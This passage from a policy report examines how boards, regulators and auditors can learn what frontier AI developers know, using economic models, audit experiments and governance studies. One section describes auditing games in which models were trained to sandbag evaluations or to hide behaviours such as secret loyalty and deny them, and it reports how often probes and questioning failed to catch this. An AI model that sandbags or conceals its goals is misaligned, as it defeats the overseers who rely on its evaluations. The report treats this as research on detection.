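The left side is the surplus that uncounted boxes add to the average, and the right side is the shortfall from concealed ones. With q at 30%, τ is about 35, so informed sellers conceal every box with fewer than 35 apples. With q at 1%, they still conceal boxes with fewer than about 9. Even a small doubt about what a company knows therefore lets it conceal its worst results, which are the ones an overseer most needs.

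The halfway checkpoint in the earlier example fits this model closely. A regulator who hears nothing about the checkpoint cannot tell whether the developer found a problem or never looked for one. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can promote favorable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks, and that unraveling is often incomplete in practice.

In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that managers disclose more when outsiders are more likely to know whether the company has received information. An overseer would therefore benefit from a right to a complete list of the tests a developer has run, with the date and model checkpoint for each, even if the list left out the results. Such a list would reveal few secrets, and if the developer withheld the results of a listed test, the overseer could suspect that they were unfavorable. But a developer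 could shorten the list by running fewer tests, so the right would work best alongside a duty to run certain tests.

An overseer's own findings can also prompt disclosure. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), managers may release news they had withheld once outsiders independently learn something bad, to show that matters are less serious than feared. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, better outside information leads the informed party to reveal more if concealment is costly, but less if disclosure is costly. In the second case, the listener can end up worse off.

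For an AI developer, the costs of disclosure include leaked trade secrets and lost legal privilege. An access law should therefore punish concealment and also reduce these costs, as US banking law does for privileged documents. Even without such help, companies sometimes disclose bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found a substantial share of negative surprises, which classical models with a fixed disclosure cost would rule out.

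### Claims that nobody can check

Many statements in a board paper are judgments, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable," that no record can prove or disprove. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it can't be verified and making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. It shows that the sender can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies.

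Suppose a model's true safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The board wants to give the model a level of freedom equal to that number, and the manager always wants a level 10 points higher. Both dislike larger misses disproportionately. The board can't trust an exact figure, because the manager would inflate it. But two coarse messages, "below 30" and "above 30," are credible. The board sets the level at 15, the middle of the range, if it hears the first message, and at 65 if it hears the second. A manager who knows that the true value is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both levels. The manager prefers the lower level when the true value is below 30 and the higher level when it is above 30, and so has no reason to lie.

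If the two sides differed by only 2 points, up to five grades would be credible. At 25 points or more, no message would convey anything. This suggests that a board can learn more by bringing management's interests closer to its own, for example by not tying bonuses to release dates. It can also ask for information that someone could check, such as the full set of scores and transcripts instead of an overall risk rating. Penalties for false statements help too, but only if the statements are specific enough to be false.

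People may be more honest than the model assumes. The laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed that people communicate less information when their interests diverge, but participants' messages were consistently more truthful than the theory predicts. A company's managers face higher stakes than laboratory participants, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to them.

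### Deciding when to check

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a business owner who knows how much a project earned and an investor who can find out only if someone pays for an audit. Before the project starts, they agree on when an audit will take place and what the owner will pay. Among contracts that don't randomize audits, the best one has the owner pay a set amount, as on a bond, with an audit only if the owner reports earning too little to pay it. Only these reports need checking, because the owner can gain from lying only by claiming to be unable to pay.

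This temptation is reversed in safety reports, because a developer gains by claiming that all is well. By the same logic, the overseer should check clean reports. If the overseer's right to information begins only when a company reports an incident, the overseer will focus on the reports least likely to be false. California's SB 53, which relies on developers' own incident reports, has this weakness.

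Checking every clean report would be expensive. Townsend shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule for when to audit, because a company that cannot predict an audit has to be careful every time. To deter a false report, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed what the company would gain. SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer the law counts as large. That fine alone might not deter such a company even if detection were certain, though lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost.

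Townsend's investor also commits to the audits in advance. Without that commitment, once the threat of audits had made companies honest, an overseer with a tight budget would be inclined to skip them because each one would look like a waste of money. Banking law prevents this by setting a schedule for examinations. Townsend's model also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which no current test of an AI model is certain to do.

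### When the checker has something to gain

An overseer who hires someone else to check the company also has to worry about whether the checker will report honestly. Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide, and can suppress this proof but not forge it. The worker will offer the supervisor up to the amount the worker would lose from exposure, so the owner has to make honest reporting worth at least that much to the supervisor. The model assumes that the supervisor and worker can trust each other to keep a secret bargain.

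Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, apply the idea to shareholders, a manager and an auditor whose methods are imperfect. Auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But increasing the manager's punishment also increases the bribe the manager can offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The harshest possible penalties are therefore not the best policy, even if audits cost nothing.

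An AI developer is more likely to buy an auditor's silence with next year's contract than with cash. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its auditor every year, and the bill's heavy daily fines would make the auditor's silence more valuable to the developer. A law with large penalties therefore needs equally strong protection for the auditor's income, for example by having a third party assign and pay the auditor. Researchers tested this remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

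Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but are assumed never to collude. That assumption is hard to defend for AI evaluators who depend on repeat contracts.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tougher board less

Directors both advise and monitor management. In Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. An independent board is more likely to interfere, so the chief executive may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board that receives more information, even though it will act on less of it.

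This argument assumes that the chief executive values control, that the board's advice is useful and that the board depends on the chief executive for information. An information right weakens the third assumption, because a board that can read the test records and question researchers itself has less to lose by being tough. A later model, *Biased Boards* (2024), similarly predicts friendly boards where the chief executive has a large information advantage, and less friendly ones where information is easier to acquire.

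The model also gives a reason to separate advice from checking. Engineers might discuss an awkward result more freely with an adviser who cannot block a release, while a different person uses the formal right to inspect. But a strict separation could keep the person with authority from hearing what the adviser learned, so the adviser would still need a way to pass on serious findings.

### A worked example

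Invented figures illustrate how much each kind of evidence can add. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious safety gap. Management learns of 70% of such gaps and discloses half of those it learns of, so it reports 35% of gaps and gives a clean report in the other 65% of cases. If there is no gap, the report is always clean.

Bayes' rule gives the chance of a gap after a clean report. It divides the probability of a gap with a clean report by the total probability of a clean report:

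(0.20 × 0.65) / (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.13 / 0.93 ≈ 14%

The report has lowered the chance from 20% to 14%, which is not much. Suppose the overseer then runs an independent test that catches 80% of gaps and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. If that test is also clean:

(0.20 × 0.65 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.026 / 0.786 ≈ 3%

But if the overseer can test only a quarter of the systems, and a gap is equally likely to be in any of them, the test catches just 20% of gaps. It then misses 80%:

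(0.20 × 0.65 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.104 / 0.864 ≈ 12%

| Evidence | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Clean report from management | 14% |
| Clean report and clean test of a quarter of the systems | 12% |
| Clean report and clean test of all systems | 3% |

The same test is almost worthless or very informative, depending on how much it covers. If management chose a quarter of the systems to open, all of which it knew were sound, the overseer would learn even less from a clean result.

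Even if management disclosed every gap it knew of, its reports would be less reliable than the full test. A clean report would still leave a 7% chance of a gap, because management never learns of 30% of gaps. An overseer who worries only about concealment will overlook the gaps that management doesn't know about.

The calculation assumes that the test is equally likely to catch a gap whether or not management knew of it or disclosed it, and that false alarms are unrelated to the report. But a gap that the company's own staff missed may be harder for anyone to find. If the test caught 80% of the gaps that management was hiding but only 40% of those management had never noticed, the chance of a gap after two clean results would be about 6% instead of 3%. An evaluator who reuses the company's own tests is especially likely to miss the same gaps.

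### What theory cannot settle

These models can show the direction of an incentive's effect, but usually not its size. They cannot be used to estimate how often managers at AI developers withhold a bad result, how many of the gaps an evaluator would catch, or how much a chief executive would hold back from a tough board. The percentages in the example are therefore invented, and changing the test's coverage reversed the practical conclusion. Measuring such effects requires experiments and data on real boards and auditors.

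Most of the models also assume the information is fixed, but an access right may change what people write down. In theory, researchers who expect an outsider to read their messages might raise doubts only in conversation, but they might also document more, because a written warning protects the person who gave it. Training a large model requires detailed logs in any case.

Suppose access did make staff more guarded, so that management learned of only 50% of gaps and the overseer's test, which relies partly on the records, caught only 60%. Two clean results would then leave about a 7% chance of a gap, which is worse than 3% but still half the chance the overseer faced with management's report alone. The greater harm might be inside the company, because managers cannot fix gaps they don't know about.

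## Experiments on auditors, inspectors and depth of access

There appears to be no randomized experiment on the overseers of an AI company. Economists have run such experiments on pollution auditors in India, changing who paid the auditor, and on government auditors in Indonesia, changing how likely an audit was. AI researchers have planted flaws in models and compared how well auditors with different kinds of access find them.

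### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

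Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

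The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

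Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

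The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from selecting better firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), in a survey about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because factories responded to honest reports when the regulator was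 likely to act on them, and it was far more likely to act on extreme readings. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Access without independence

The auditors had the same access under both sets of rules. They arranged their visits in advance and measured the same pollutants with the same technology, so the experiment cannot show what more access would have achieved. Auditors who could measure emissions directly in the chimney still misreported them, which shows that access may achieve little when the auditor depends on the company for income.

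The experiment also cannot separate the effects of assignment, pay and rechecking, because the researchers introduced all three together. Two comparisons offer some evidence on pay and rechecking. When accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new rules, relative to factories under the old rules. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after the engineers had rechecked their work there. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the second tentative.

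They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody rechecks the work, an auditor can take the higher pay and change nothing. If factories still choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win contracts, even with rechecks. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have this second problem, because the developer would choose its auditor. The Under Secretary's power to send in a second firm could serve as a recheck on the bill's licensed verifiers. The threat would be more credible if the Under Secretary sent a second firm to recheck some assessments at random every year, whether or not anyone had complained.

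The Gujarat rules would need changes to work at an AI developer. A pollution auditor needs about three days a year at a factory, but an AI auditor may need weeks just to learn how a company's systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning about the client is expensive. Rechecking would also be harder, because competent evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers. Rechecks would therefore work best for questions with definite answers.

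Better auditors also did not lead more factories to submit audits. In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and a little over a third of factories in each group did not file one. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but there are signs that especially dirty factories under the old rules were avoiding the audit. The law was strict enough on paper, since the penalty for not filing was closure and disconnection from water and electricity.

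### When more inspections did little

Gujarat's regulator also sends out its own inspectors. In an experiment alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

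The researchers used the experiment's data to model how the regulator chooses its targets. The regulator visited half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, but it is consistent with the weak effect of the extra visits.

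The result qualifies the theoretical case for random audits. An unpredictable audit deters only a company that has something to hide and expects a penalty, and many of the extra visits went to factories that the regulator had little reason to worry about. But a regulator that visits only the factories it suspects will seldom discover that it was wrong about the rest, and this regulator had poor information about pollution. The simulations suggest that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

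There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an overseer's main choice is which of the thousands of logs, test results and checkpoints inside each one to examine. The Gujarat experiment suggests letting overseers follow their suspicions and giving them enough information to form some, such as a complete list of tests or a record of interventions in training. Bank examiners already follow their suspicions when they choose which loan files to open. Examining a smaller random sample as well would show whether overseers' suspicions lead them to the right records.

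### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) varied the chance of an audit without changing the auditors' pay. The experiment took place in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a typical village's annual budget. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers, and normally faced a 4% chance that the government's audit agency would check its work. Before construction began, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that they would definitely be audited. The auditors would examine the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at a public meeting.

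To measure corruption separately from the audits, Olken sent engineers to dig core samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure the loss.

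In villages without the certain audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Five of Olken's six main estimates of the reduction are between 7.6 and 9.1 percentage points. The sixth, which in effect leaves out some villages, is 4.8 points, small enough to be due to chance.

The expectation of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already had a first audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one. This supports fixed schedules for examining AI developers, because a company that knows an examination is coming has more reason to fix problems beforehand than one that officials examine only after an incident.

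Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. One reason is the kind of evidence the auditors collected. They found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger correctly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules and 17% lacked sufficient receipts. Such lapses are suspicious but do not prove theft. Villages that scored better on paperwork did tend to have less money missing, so the findings were informative. An auditor checking whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework would probably find many problems of this type. These findings would be useful but might not be strong enough to justify a penalty.

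Punishment was also weak, because village officials were rarely prosecuted. Audits seemed to work best where the village head would face reelection within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages when they were audited. Election dates were not randomized, so other differences between villages could explain some of this, but it is consistent with the results from Gujarat, where information also had the largest effect on people who stood to lose something when it came out.

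The officials appear to have cheated where checking was hardest. Reported prices closely matched market prices, which anyone could look up. All the missing money was in the quantities of materials and labor, and finding it took core samples and interviews with workers. In an AI company's safety report, it might likewise be easy to check a score on a public benchmark but hard to check how many unfavorable test runs the company left out.

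Audits may also have shifted some corruption into hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Across all households, the chance of getting such work was 30%. Officials may simply have hired workers they trusted in order to pass the audit, and Olken considers the evidence for nepotism suggestive but not conclusive. The possibility is still a reason not to limit what auditors examine too narrowly, for example to released models.

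### Opening the meeting to more people

Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the checking. Village teams had to explain their spending at public meetings, but the village head usually issued the invitations and could favor supporters. In some villages, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 extra invitations. In others, they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and had a summary of the answers read out at the meeting.

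Attendance rose by about 40% in villages that received only invitations, and where forms were available, villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. But total missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while no one in particular was responsible for protecting the quality of a road that benefited everyone.

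The forms did reduce missing money when schools distributed them, bypassing the village government. When officials helped hand them out, a disproportionate share could go to the officials' supporters. The internal whistleblower channels that California requires of large AI developers could have a similar problem. An anonymous channel protects the people who use it, but the company may still influence who hears about it and who feels encouraged to report. Directors or regulators could reduce that influence by contacting staff directly.

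### From arguments about access to auditing games

These experiments concern people who misreport facts that a competent visitor could establish. In AI, even an honest auditor may not be able to establish the facts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the 2024 paper discussed earlier, argued that auditors need more than the ability to question a model. Researchers have since run auditing games to test how much different kinds of access help. In these games, one team gives a model a hidden flaw, and another team that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) described an early game that inspired a later one at the UK AI Security Institute.

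The institute's game concerned sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A sandbagging model could pass a test for dangerous capabilities and reach the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

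In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours, about a week for four people. It could question the models, read transcripts of their tests and use probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models.

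The white-box evidence was better than the black-box evidence, but not good enough. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on honest models, and the blue team struggled to decide how much to trust them. Most of the blue team's mistakes came from relying too heavily on transcripts and questioning, which made honest but odd models look like sandbaggers.

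In the second phase the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, including the one the team had missed. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five.

For many purposes, an overseer only needs to know whether a model has an ability, not whether the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. An outside evaluator doing the same would need permission to modify a copy of the model. That goes beyond both black-box and white-box access, and Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not mention it, so a law or contract that lists an evaluator's rights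 should explicitly include training.

The scores are not reliable detection rates, because there was only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice game. Black-box methods mostly worked in the practice game, although one sandbagging model went undetected. The red team also trained sandbagging into models directly, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch, if it revealed the plan in its written reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to the auditor's methods. The blue team's limited time may also have affected the results. A team of four working for the twenty business days that the EU's code of practice recommends would have about four times as many hours as the blue team had in the first phase.

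### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of small numbers in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. It made ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

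| What the agent could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, a separate automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and more flexible ways to prompt the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The best black-box tool: a helper model that also wrote many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| A white-box tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

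More flexible prompting barely helped the agent when it worked alone. When a helper model generated the prompts, the same prompting methods raised the agent's success rate to between 52% and 58%. The agent had essentially the same access to the model in both cases, so the improvement came from using that access better. A right to test a model may be of little use to an evaluator without the staff, software and computing budget to test it thoroughly.

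White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. For these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. For models that had learned from example conversations instead, it was about 34% with or without the tools. With the harder models, tools that had helped elsewhere often lowered the agent's success rate.

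More information can make an auditor less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or saw the right evidence without drawing the right conclusion. A tool that revealed the flaw when researchers tested it separately could therefore still fail to help the agent find the flaw. Directors with limited time can have the same difficulty.

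Giving the agent reports from Petri lowered its overall success rate but changed which behaviors it tended to find. With the reports, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 when it used chat alone. It identified a behavior related to animal welfare in 37 investigations, down from 60. An overseer may therefore learn more from two evaluators who use different methods than from one who does twice as much testing with the same method.

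These results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they look. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far less capable than later ones, and could write only 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in each investigation. A stronger auditor might make better use of activations. Some of the hidden behaviors, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation, so black-box testing is well suited to finding them. AuditBench was not designed to measure how well auditors would do against models that can recognize a test, which is the concern behind Apollo Research's case for deeper access. The sandbagging game came closer to measuring this, and in that game the probes outperformed questioning.

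### Auditors who know there is something to find

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the agent was instructed to identify it and given ten guesses. If an evaluator gave a board ten suspicions and nine were wrong, the directors would still have most of the work to do. A real evaluator also has to consider that nothing may be wrong, and AuditBench's success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none.

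The sandbagging game did include innocent models, and false accusations accounted for three of the blue team's four mistakes in the first phase. They would matter even more if real sandbagging is rare. Suppose that one model in 20 sandbags, and that a method catches 80% of sandbaggers but also flags 20% of honest models. The chance that a flagged model is really sandbagging is then:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

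About five out of six accusations would be false. After several of these, a developer would have good grounds to dispute the next one, and a regulator could hardly stop a release on that evidence alone. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 2% would raise the share of accusations that are correct to about 68%, while catching every sandbagger would raise it only to about 21%. Designers of detection methods for regulators should therefore worry at least as much about false alarms as about missed cases.

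Other evidence about the company could help settle doubtful cases, but the auditors in these exercises could study only the model. They had no access to its training records and no staff to interview. In the earlier example, an evaluator who had read a note about the repair at the halfway checkpoint would have known which behavior to look for. Such knowledge might help an evaluator more than another way of reading activations would.

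Researchers could test this with little extra work, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data. One group of auditors could get only the model, a second the model and its training records, and a third the model and a summary written by someone who wants the model to pass. Including models with no hidden behavior would show whether the records also reduce false accusations.

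## Statistical studies of company boards and bank examinations

Economists can't give some boards good information and others bad, so they look for events that changed who oversaw a company or what the overseers could see. Such events include a new law, a supervisor's surprise inspections and the closure of a regulator's local offices. These studies cover real directors and banks over many years, but each assumes that no other change at the same time could explain the results.

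### Adding outsiders to a board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required fully independent audit committees, and the main American stock exchanges soon required a majority of each company's board to be independent. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outside directors. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference to estimate how adding outsiders affected a company's performance. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard.

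Duchin and colleagues could not see what information directors received, so they used stock analysts as a proxy. They treated a company as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it and if the analysts' earnings forecasts were accurate and close to one another. Their 2007 draft, whose figures may differ from the published ones, covers 2,897 companies, 36% of which did not comply with the audit committee rule in 2000. It estimates that raising outsiders' share of a board by ten percentage points increased the yearly return on assets by 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to learn about and reduced it by 3.9 points at the hardest. The two effects roughly canceled out on average, which may be why earlier research had found so little connection between independent boards and performance.

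The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The average board had ten members, so raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points means adding about one outsider. According to the draft, adding that one outsider raised a company's five-year stock return by 88 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 69 in the second.

A frontier AI developer probably belongs with the companies that outsiders find hard to learn about, because even an analyst who forecasts its revenue perfectly may know nothing about its training runs. The study therefore gives reason not to rely on independence alone when adding directors to such a company. It does not show that better access would have made the outsiders useful. Companies that analysts find hard to forecast may also be the ones that most need insiders' expertise on the board, and an outsider with full access to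 the records would still lack that expertise. The study also measures financial performance, which may fall in the short term when a director does the job well by delaying a dangerous model.

### What directors know and what they ask

Critics of independent boards argue that executives can withhold information from directors. Ravina and Sapienza (2009), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, tested this indirectly by measuring the returns directors earned when they traded their own company's shares. A director with no inside knowledge should do no better than the market on average.

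Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors earned substantially more than the market when they bought shares, and that executives at the same company did only a little better over most periods. Directors on the audit committee did better than other independent directors at the same company. Their committee work may have taught them more, although companies may choose their most financially skilled directors for that committee. The gap between executives and independent directors was wider at companies with weak governance, where shareholders most need an informed board.

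According to the 2006 working paper, independent directors also beat the market when they sold shares shortly before bad news or around the time their company announced corrections to its past accounts. Some of them apparently sensed trouble before the public did. The trades do not show whether those directors also raised the problem with management or could have prevented it, but they do show that an informed director may act on information privately instead of using it to oversee the company.

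Trading profits are a narrow measure of knowledge. They reflect only facts that move the share price, and only the knowledge of directors who trade. A director could know a lot about next quarter's earnings but nothing about the halfway checkpoint in the earlier example.

Board minutes show more directly what boards do. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. The records covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings from 2007 to 2009, according to a summary by NBER, an American economic research organization. Two-thirds of the issues boards discussed concerned supervising management. Boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of issues and asked for more information or an update on 8%. On 99% of issues, they had only one option to consider.

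In 63% of these boards' meetings, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once. Disagreement may also have been rare because managers dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. The minutes omit whatever directors settled by telephone beforehand. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether boards that asked more questions oversaw their companies better. Government-controlled companies may also differ from privately owned ones.

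Directors who see only the proposal to release a model can't weigh it against the alternatives that management rejected, even if they ask good questions. Safety staff might have wanted another month of testing, for example, or a release to fewer customers. Requiring board papers to include the main rejected alternatives, and who favored them, would add perhaps a page and reveal some of the staff dissent that summaries tend to leave out.

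### Who uncovers corporate fraud

People other than official overseers discover many corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. In a 2007 version of the paper, employees account for 19% of the cases, industry regulators for 16%, auditors and the media for 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 6%. People and organizations whose job included looking for fraud uncovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterward.

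Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to access and partly to incentives. Employees come across fraud at work, while an outside auditor has to look for it. But employees who report fraud may lose their careers. If the fraud is against the government, American law can give the person who reports it a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced who detected fraud without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Protection from retaliation, which California's SB 53 offers to some AI employees, is a weaker incentive because at best it leaves them no worse off for reporting.

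These percentages overstate the share of all frauds that each group detects, because the data omit frauds that nobody discovered. If another 200 frauds went undiscovered for every 100 that came to light, the 14 that auditors found would be less than 5% of the total. The data also omit frauds that auditors stopped before they became public scandals and frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit, which makes auditors look less effective than they are. A company has thousands of employees and only one outside audit firm, so employees' larger share of discoveries does not mean that any one employee is more likely than the auditor to find a fraud.

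Even so, an overseer who hears only from management and the auditor would miss many of the people who discover fraud in practice.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A large bank must estimate how much its trading desk could lose. Regulators use the estimate to decide how much capital, or shareholders' money, the bank needs to absorb losses. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so it has a reason to be optimistic. The bank makes the estimate with its own statistical model, which it has considerable freedom in designing.

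Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, checked these estimates against banks' later losses. A bank might report that on 99 trading days out of 100 it will lose no more than $10 million. If the estimate is right, the bank should lose more than that on about one day in 100, or 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. This holds for cautious and reckless banks alike, because a reckless bank should report a larger amount. Too many of these larger losses, called breaches, suggest that the estimate was too low.

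The study covers some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. Breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis years of 2007 to 2009, although the average for the whole period, 0.54, looks healthy. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. So banks' estimates were least reliable when the banks were weakest, and this relationship was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

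Bad luck or poor modeling could also produce breaches, and a crisis might hit the banks with the poorest models hardest. To separate these explanations from deliberate optimism, Begley and colleagues used an international rule that subjects banks with more than four breaches in a year to extra scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Banks just above this limit had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Modeling skill is unlikely to differ that much between a bank with four breaches and one with five. A more plausible explanation is that banks already facing extra scrutiny had less reason to be careful. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove what anyone at the banks intended. It also suggests that penalties should keep rising with repeated misreporting, so that a company that has already crossed the limit still has a reason to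 report accurately.

Banks' estimates of loan risk show the same bias. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, examined loans that several banks had made jointly to one borrower, so every bank was judging the same risk. The banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates to their regulators.

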